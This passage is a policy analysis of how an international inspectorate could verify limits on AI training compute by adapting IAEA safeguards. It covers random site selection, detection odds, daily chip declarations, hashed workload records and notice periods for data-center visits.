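For forbidden computation, how the chips are connected and how the operator uses them also matter. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its verification paper, most AI chips can either train models or run finished ones. A site could therefore change groups without changing its hardware. The inspectorate couldn't limit the draw to well-known AI developers either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and that the total was probably under half even with Google's and Meta's AI labs included.

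#### What a violation leaves behind

An inspector could discover that a chip is missing at any time until someone replaces it. Chips are much easier to move than spent fuel, so an owner with a week's notice could borrow replacements from another site. Visiting several sites on the same day would make this harder, as it does at reactors.

A data center operator can stop a forbidden run in seconds, start an innocent one and delete the files before an inspector gets inside. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can swab the equipment for traces of uranium weeks later. A chip keeps no trace of the model it trained last month, so the evidence has to be recorded while the chip is running.

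*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such recorder. It would capture all traffic between a data center's computers and the outside world and keep a time-stamped digital fingerprint of it. The operator would later have to show that its declared computations matched the fingerprints. The fingerprints would work rather like a mailbox declaration, because the operator couldn't change them. The method checks what happened at a known site and doesn't address undeclared sites.

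With a recorder in place, an inspector would not have to arrive during a violation to detect it. A three-day run might remain detectable for a year, as a broken seal does, and random visits could check the recorders for tampering. But these tools aren't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Koopmanschap and Barten also keep shutdown as an option for cases where monitoring leaves doubt. Inspectors can confirm that chips are off much more easily than they can confirm what running chips are doing.

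#### Hidden data centers

The IAEA visits declared reactors less often when it is satisfied that a country has no hidden plants. Nobody can rule out hidden AI chips in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million are unaccounted for worldwide, even after allowing for chips whose owners investigators could probably still trace.

Smaller hidden sites are harder to find. In a test, one program for spotting data centers in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a modest building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. If the owner is trying to avoid detection, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site near the top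 of that range could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

New chips should be easier to account for. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart, and inspectors could follow each chip from there to a declared site. The stock of unaccounted-for chips would then stop growing and slowly wear out. Until those chips wear out, careful inspection of declared sites could push cheating elsewhere. MIRI warns that monitoring large data centers gives violators a reason to spread their training over many small ones.

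An AI inspectorate therefore couldn't use the IAEA's justification for visiting declared sites less often. It could still select sites at random if it lacked the staff to visit them all, but it would have to admit that skipping some sites lowered its chance of detection.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

Some critics doubt that governments would ever agree to nuclear-style inspections of AI. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, Mark Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic." Some arms-control agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that it was vulnerable to the other. A country leading in AI has less reason to accept limits, or even to warn others of what it is building, if its lead might become permanent. This is a good reason to doubt that an inspectorate will exist soon, but it doesn't affect how inspectors should choose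 sites if governments do create one. Daley still thinks the methods of arms control are useful for working out what inspectors would need to see.

His other objection is harder to answer. Access that gives one side assurance can expose the other side's secrets, and better AI analysis increases this risk because it can infer more from the same data. The IAEA faced this problem at centrifuge plants, where inspectors look at the pipes without learning how to build the machines. A similar compromise seems workable for counting chips. Checking computations is more sensitive because the evidence may include the model itself, which is far easier to steal than a centrifuge. Baker and colleagues propose secure computers that would run agreed tests and release little more than the result, but they expect existing versions to be vulnerable to hackers.

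Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor inspections but see three weaknesses in the comparison. One is that AI chips have both civilian and dangerous uses, so inspectors must judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a banned substance is present. This contrast is fair for chemical weapons but weaker for the IAEA, which has always dealt with material that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. An agreement could also set a limit on training in advance, so that inspectors would only have to check whether an operator had exceeded it. The limit might be a poor guide to danger, but negotiators would have to fix that, not inspectors.

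Pay is another weakness. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could check serial numbers and seals without such engineers, but it would need some of them to judge whether a log of computations was plausible. This is another reason that checking for missing chips is easier than checking how chips were used.

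The third is speed, and the critics are mostly right about it. The Uppsala team estimates that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the countries with centrifuge technology took more than two years to agree on how to inspect one kind of plant. The rules for choosing sites by lot could last, because they don't depend on what the chips can do. But the limits, the groups of similar sites and the tests for dummy chips would all need frequent revision, and an agreement that required every government's consent for each change would soon be out of date.

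No formula can settle how many visits are enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required such inspections. An AI inspectorate could calculate what three or seven visits would probably catch, but governments would still have to decide how often they were willing to miss a violation.

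## A one-year inspection plan for AI data centers on IAEA lines

Suppose countries have agreed to inspections and declared 300 AI data centers, and the inspectorate can make 84 visits in its first year. The plan below divides those visits much as the IAEA might. The numbers are hypothetical and are meant to illustrate how much such a plan would detect and what it would require from operators.

### How the plan divides 84 visits

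The 20 sites with the most computing power each get one inventory check, on a date the operator knows in advance. The other 280 sites go into a pool. Every quarter, the inspectorate draws 14 of them by lot and visits them on dates it keeps secret. Visited sites stay in the pool and can be drawn again the next quarter. The inspectorate reserves the remaining eight visits for questions about a country as a whole, such as whether it has imported more chips than its sites have declared.

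| Part of the plan | Visits | IAEA practice behind it | Condition for borrowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly check of the 20 largest sites | 20 | Physical inventory verification | Complete chip lists, and tests that expose dummy chips |
| Draw of 14 from 280 each quarter | 56 | Random interim inspection | Similar sites, a secret draw, and evidence that lasts until the visit |
| Reserve | 8 | Complementary access, and extra visits under a state-level approach | A right to visit undeclared places, and information about where to look |
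| Daily filing by all 300 sites | None | Mailbox declaration | Operators file before they know who will get a visit |

Large sites get a yearly check because they could complete a forbidden computation fastest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the IAEA also considers a plant's size. Smaller sites still have to be in the draw, because their owners could link several of them to train one model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that such training will lose little efficiency and concludes that inspections must cover small data centers too.

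The 280 smaller sites would be inspected far less often than reactors are. The IAEA checks every reactor once a year and makes random visits on top of that. Under this plan, about 228 of the 280 sites would get no visit in an average year, and a site would wait five years on average for its first visit. Checking all 300 sites every year while keeping the random visits and the reserve would take 364 visits a year.

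That would still be a modest program by nuclear standards. In 2024, the IAEA's verifications took an average of 4.7 days in the field. At that rate, 84 visits would take about 390 days, less than 3% of the agency's total, and 364 visits would take about 1,700 days. *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, which covers visits to facilities across a whole country, reverses the order of this plan by setting the required chance and speed of detection first and then looking for an efficient schedule. An inspectorate with a real mandate should do the same, instead of letting its budget determine the chance and speed of detection.

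The reserve of eight visits a year for the whole world is also small, and investigating one serious suspicion could use it up. By comparison, *Article X* of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and a majority of the treaty's executive council could change that limit. The inspectorate should keep the size of the reserve secret and be able to ask for more visits, because a country that knew all eight had been used would have less to fear for the rest of the year.

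### What the plan would catch

Each site in the pool has a 14/280, or 5%, chance of a visit in any quarter. By the formula used for reactors, a site with a year-long violation has about a 19% chance of at least one visit during the year (1 − 0.95⁴). If ten of the 280 sites have year-long violations, inspectors have about an 88% chance of visiting at least one of them during the year. The table also shows the chance of detection if inspectors who visit a site with a violation find it only half the time.

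| Violation | A visit always finds it | A visit finds it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One site, all year | 19% | 10% |
| Ten sites, all year | 88% | 64% |
| One site, for 30 days | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The left-hand column is nearly right for missing chips. If a tenth of the chips at a large site are dummies, inspectors who test 23 chips at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one. That would put the yearly figure for one site at about 17%. Scher and Thiergart rate counting chips and checking their identities as highly feasible within a year. For forbidden computation, even the right-hand column is optimistic unless equipment has recorded what the chips did, because inspectors who arrive during the run might see only chips at work.

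Whether a 19% chance of getting caught deters anyone depends on the penalty. Under the condition for nuclear inspections, cheating at one site isn't worthwhile if the loss from getting caught is more than 4.4 times the gain from succeeding. If a visit has only a 50% chance of finding the violation, the multiple rises to 9.4. For cheating at ten sites, the multiple is 0.14, or 0.56 with the less reliable visits. A company that might lose its supply of chips could well be deterred from cheating at one site, but a government that expected a lasting military advantage from a secret model probably wouldn't be.

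The plan is therefore good at deterring an owner who wants to remove chips from many sites, but it is poor at catching a patient violator who uses only one site and even worse at catching a short computation. Splitting a 30-day run among ten linked sites would raise the chance of a visit during the run to only about 15%, and the inspectors would see only a tenth of the run. The plan would also miss undeclared chips unless something led inspectors to use a reserve visit.

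Once inspectors finish the yearly check at one of the 20 largest sites, the operator can expect no routine visit for a year. The inspectorate could fix this by including these sites in the quarterly draw and picking 15 of all 300 sites each time. Every site would still have a 5% chance of being picked each quarter, and the total would rise only from 84 visits a year to 88.

Scher and colleagues would go much further and require continuous verification at declared sites. They cite American slaughterhouses as a precedent, since these may not operate unless government inspectors are present. Keeping two inspectors at each of the 20 largest sites every day would take 14,600 inspector-days a year, about as many as the IAEA's entire field effort. Governments could afford this if they considered the danger great enough, but they would need a different kind of inspectorate, with inspectors stationed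 at sites instead of visiting them.

More random visits would help, but inspectors would have to draw 45 sites a quarter to have an even chance of visiting a particular site in the pool within a year, bringing the year's total to 208 visits. Better records are probably a cheaper way to improve the plan, because they can extend the period during which a visit would find something.

### A mailbox for data centers

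The operator of a fuel plant files each declaration before knowing whether an inspector will come. Data centers could file chip lists and workload records the same way.

A chip list would give the serial number and rack position of every chip, and any arrivals, removals and failures since the previous day. An operator that had secretly moved 1,000 of its 10,000 chips elsewhere would have to decide every evening what to file. If it lists the chips as present, inspectors may come the next day and find dummies. If it lists them as removed, it has to say where they went, and inspectors can look for them there. If operators could file after the inspectorate announced a visit, the violator could file false lists all year and correct them only when inspectors were on their way.

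The United States already requires something similar of some data centers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, sites with "validated end user" status, an advance approval to receive controlled chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Two reports a year are too few for a mailbox, because chips could leave in January and return in June without either report showing they were gone. But these sites already keep the logs, and filing them daily would mostly require software.

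The inspectorate should receive the chip lists in full so that it can compare them, which helps guard against borrowed chips. If the same serial number appears at two sites on one evening, at least one list is false, and the inspectorate knows this before visiting either site.

Workload records would state which jobs ran on which chips, and when. They are far more sensitive because they could reveal a company's customers and methods, so the operator could keep the records and file only a hash, a short string of characters computed from them. Changing even one character of a record would change the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the record. Operators should also mix a random number into each record, since otherwise someone could guess the contents and test the guess against the hash.

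A hash shows that a record hasn't changed since the operator filed it, but someone still has to check at least some of the records to find out whether they were true when filed.

### Filing first and checking a random part later

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 combine early filing with random checks. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running random segments of declared training on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results roughly match what the operator claimed.

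*SciCheck* (2026) details the steps for scientists who want to verify each other's training runs. The scientist divides the run into segments, saves the model's state at the start and end of each, and records the data used. The scientist then files a single hash covering all the saved states from one pass through the data. A random number generated only after the filing selects the segments to check, so the scientist can't predict which ones they will be. The verifier loads the starting state of each selected segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the saved end state. If the scientist was honest, the two differ only by small rounding effects.

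If a fraudulent operator fabricated 5% of the segments, checking 45 of them would give a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, so the method takes the least work, relative to the computing it covers, for the largest models.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies similar arithmetic to all the data entering and leaving a data center. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing it, however much traffic the site handles. But at a site with 100,000 H100 chips, 0.1% of a year's computing is enough for a training run slightly larger than MIRI's draft treaty would permit. The inspectorate would need 32,000 challenges to find misreporting a tenth as large with the same confidence. Equating a share of the records with a share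 of the computing is only a rough guide, because a small share of the traffic can correspond to a large share of the computing.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to audit a company that sells access to an AI model. The company publishes a hash of the model and logs some of the numbers the model produces as it answers requests. The auditor sends ordinary requests and reveals its identity only after receiving the answers. The company must then prove that the hashed model produced them. Even for the largest open models, the log takes about a kilobyte per token (a piece of a word). An inspectorate could use this method to check that a site was running the model it had declared, but it would learn nothing about models the site didn't offer to customers.

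Most of these checks don't require travel. The inspectorate could challenge the records of all 300 sites every quarter and use its visits for what only a person on site can check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival governments, divides the work this way. Equipment captures evidence of everything the chips do, and the verifier later challenges a random sample of that evidence. Inspectors occasionally examine seals, sensors and the devices that record the traffic.

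The draft also warns about innocent errors. A record may fail to match its hash because of a software fault rather than a violation, and a guilty operator will blame a software fault too. With 3,200 challenges at each of 300 sites, the inspectorate would make 960,000 challenges a quarter. If one in 100,000 failed for innocent reasons, there would be about ten false alarms every quarter, more than the eight reserve visits could cover in a year. The agreement would therefore need a procedure for settling most of them remotely.

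More fundamentally, re-running a declared job can't reveal one the operator left out. Inspectors also have to show that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time, which is the harder problem described earlier. *SciCheck* and *IMMACULATE* deal with scientists and companies that might cut corners, and neither was tested against a government. Harack and colleagues judge that countries couldn't verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. In its first year, then, the inspectorate could rely on chip lists but would have to treat workload records as a trial.

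#### A draw that countries can check

Countries will want proof that the inspectorate draws sites fairly, and it could adapt a rule from a 2026 paper to provide it. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* describes a network in which strangers' computers run AI models for each other. Each finished job has a receipt. After the deadline for filing receipts, the network publishes a random number, and a formula combines it with each receipt to give a value between 0 and 1. If the value is below the audit rate, say 0.05, the job gets an audit. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator can't secretly choose whose jobs to audit.

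A data-center inspectorate couldn't copy this exactly, because every site would learn the result at the same moment as the inspectors. It could fix this by adding a secret number. Before the quarter begins, it would publish a hash of the secret number. It would then combine the secret number with a public random one to draw the sites. After the last visit of the quarter, it would publish the secret number so that any country, including one that complained about being visited twice in a row, could check that the inspectorate had visited the sites the formula selected.

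### How much notice to give

The right notice period depends on how long an operator would need to undo the violation. An operator can stop a forbidden computation in seconds, but replacing missing chips can take hours or days. Suppose a site has 20 crews, each able to install one eight-chip server in an hour. Replacing 1,000 chips would take a little over six hours, and replacing 10,000 would take about two and a half days, plus the time to bring them back to the site. With two hours' notice, the crews could replace at most 320.

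| Violation | Time to undo it | Longest useful notice |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden room full of chips | Weeks, if the operator has to rebuild | One week |
| 10,000 missing chips | About 2.5 days, plus transport | 24 hours |
| 1,000 missing chips | About 6 hours, plus transport | 2 hours |
| A cable that bypasses the recording equipment | Minutes | None |
| A forbidden computation | Seconds | No notice is short enough without records |

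The times for moving chips are guesses, and an inspectorate should replace them with results from field trials. A large company might move chips faster if it has more crews or keeps spare servers already loaded on trucks.

It would be better to give two hours' notice for every random visit than to give a week for some and two hours for others, depending on what the inspectors want to check. If the notice varied that way, the operator could infer from it what they were looking for. Operators of centrifuge plants already accept two hours, and their secrets are at least as sensitive as the layout of a server hall. Even with notice this short, inspectors won't catch a bypass cable in place, so they have to rely on seals that show whether anyone has opened the equipment.

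For the yearly checks, operators know the date well ahead, so inspectors would depend on the nightly chip lists to expose borrowed chips.

Longer notice does less harm if someone is monitoring the site's entrances. Under *Article X*, officials could watch a site while inspectors waited to enter, and could inspect people and vehicles that left. To detect missing chips, they would also have to inspect what arrived. Scher and Thiergart propose permanent joint monitoring of the entrances through which chips pass, and expect it to be feasible in less than two years. With cameras at the loading doors, 24 hours' notice would work nearly as well as two hours' notice.

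Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which trusted servers measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal, which sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Nvidia is developing a version of this method. The method could reveal that chips had gone to another continent, but it probably couldn't distinguish a declared site from a warehouse in the next town. An operator might also be able to disguise the delay. The method is therefore better for deciding where to send inspectors than for replacing them.

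When inspectors check computation, whether the operator has already filed its records matters more than how much notice it gets. The operator can't change records it has already filed, so a day's notice makes little difference. Arriving unannounced also makes little difference if the records haven't been filed.

### Sites that open during the year

New data centers open throughout the year, so a plan that fixes its list in January would soon be out of date. If a site opened in early April and joined the pool only in July, its operator would have almost three months without any risk of a random visit. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁵ operations each.

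The inspectorate could avoid this gap by giving each new site its own draw on the day it opens, with the same 5% chance of a visit that quarter. It should also draw a fixed share of the pool instead of a fixed number of sites. If the pool grew from 280 to 310 and the inspectorate still drew 14, each site's chance would fall from 5% to 4.5%, and it would keep falling as the industry grew.

The inspectorate should know about a new site before it opens. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, as in the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a shipment to an address that isn't on the list would be an early sign of an undeclared site and a good reason to use a reserve visit.

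Construction is also the best time to look for hidden rooms. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants while they are being built, and Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors do the same at data centers to make sure no concealed space could hold a second set of chips. They list this as a supplementary measure because a government could build a secret site elsewhere. The plan's 84 visits include none for construction. If 30 sites opened in a year, visiting each once would raise the total to 114, so the inspectorate would probably have to limit these checks to the largest sites.

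The inspectorate should also decide what counts as one site, because an owner could try to stay out of the top 20 by declaring one campus as four separate data centers. Buildings that share a fast network connection should count as one site. The inspectorate should redo the ranking every quarter.

### Protecting commercial secrets

Operators will object that inspectors could learn how many chips a company has, how it connects them, who its customers are and perhaps how its models work. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Governments will raise the same objection about sites that do military or intelligence work.

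Counting chips exposes relatively little information, because inspectors need only the serial numbers, the rack positions and a few minutes with each chip they test. The operator's staff can accompany them throughout, as escorts do in nuclear arms control. Under *Article X*, both the country requesting a challenge inspection and the country receiving it would have to approve the inspectors, who could share only information relevant to the treaty. As with IAEA inspectors, approval should come well before any visit, so that the request for approval doesn't reveal that a visit is coming.

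Avellar and Grunewald want companies to send the facility layout, the inventory and the names of their escorts before an inspection. That makes sense for scheduled visits, but for random ones, all 300 sites should file these documents in January and keep them current.

Workload records need stronger protection. In the design for recording a data center's traffic, the inspectorate receives only hashes. A passive splitter in the cable gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectorate, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are getting out. Challenged records go to a secure facility for testing, and nobody from the inspectorate sees the contents. The operator has to store the underlying data for as long as the agreement allows challenges, which could be expensive for a busy site.

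The inspectorate's own reports could also reveal secrets. If it published the number of chips at each site, competitors would learn how fast a company was growing. It could instead publish worldwide figures for the number of visits, the share of chips tested, and the number of discrepancies found and resolved. News of a visit might move a company's share price, even though the site was chosen by lottery. It would be safer to release the names of visited sites only to governments, which need them to check the draw.

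### Fewer visits for a clean record

Under integrated safeguards, countries with the broader conclusion usually get fewer routine inspections. Countries where AI inspectors have found nothing for several years will ask for fewer inspections too.

They would have a reasonable case, since visiting sites that always pass seems wasteful when the inspectorate can make so few visits. Suppose half of the 280 sites are in countries with clean records. Each quarter, the inspectorate could draw four of those 140 sites and ten of the 140 elsewhere. With the same 56 visits a year, the chance of visiting a given site at least once in the year would be 11% in countries with clean records and 26% elsewhere, compared with 19% for all sites under the original plan.

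Fewer visits could also be a reward for accepting other kinds of scrutiny. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the IAEA's additional protocol is voluntary, so the countries that cause the most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections. The prospect of lighter routine inspection gives other countries a practical reason to accept the protocol. An AI agreement could offer the same exchange to countries that let inspectors trace their chip purchases or install recording equipment.

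The case against is stronger, at least for now. The IAEA reduces inspections because it has looked for undeclared activity across the country and found no sign of it, not because the country has behaved well. AI inspectors have no equivalent finding. Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 4.5 million advanced chips can't be traced to a specific company. Of these, 1.12 million are probably in China and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them small known companies. A country could have a perfect record at its declared sites while also having a secret data center full of such chips.

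A clean record under this plan would also be very weak evidence of compliance. Inspectors have a 54% chance of never visiting a particular site in the pool in three years (0.95¹²). Suppose one country in ten is hiding a violation at a single declared site. After three years without a discovery, the chance that a given country is hiding one would fall only from one in ten to about one in 18, even if inspectors never missed a violation at a site they visited. Three years of clean visits to declared sites would hardly change the estimated chance of a violation at an undeclared site.

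The reduction would also be easy to exploit. A government could obey the rules until it qualified and then cheat at a site with an 11% chance of a visit. The countries with the most data centers would probably be among the first to qualify, so they would gain the most from the reduction.

The inspectorate should therefore not reduce visits for a clean record alone. It could reconsider once it can match chip factories' output to the declared lists and has searched seriously for older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think if inspectors can track all new chips, they will need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. That search would be the closest equivalent to the IAEA's broader conclusion, though it would be harder to complete in a country with many small data centers.

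Until then, it would be better to base reductions on a site's equipment than on its country. A site with cameras at its loading doors and chips that regularly confirm their location gives inspectors evidence between visits, so it could reasonably face a 3% chance of a visit each quarter instead of 5%. Operators in any country could qualify on the same terms. If the cameras failed, the site would return to 5% at the next draw.
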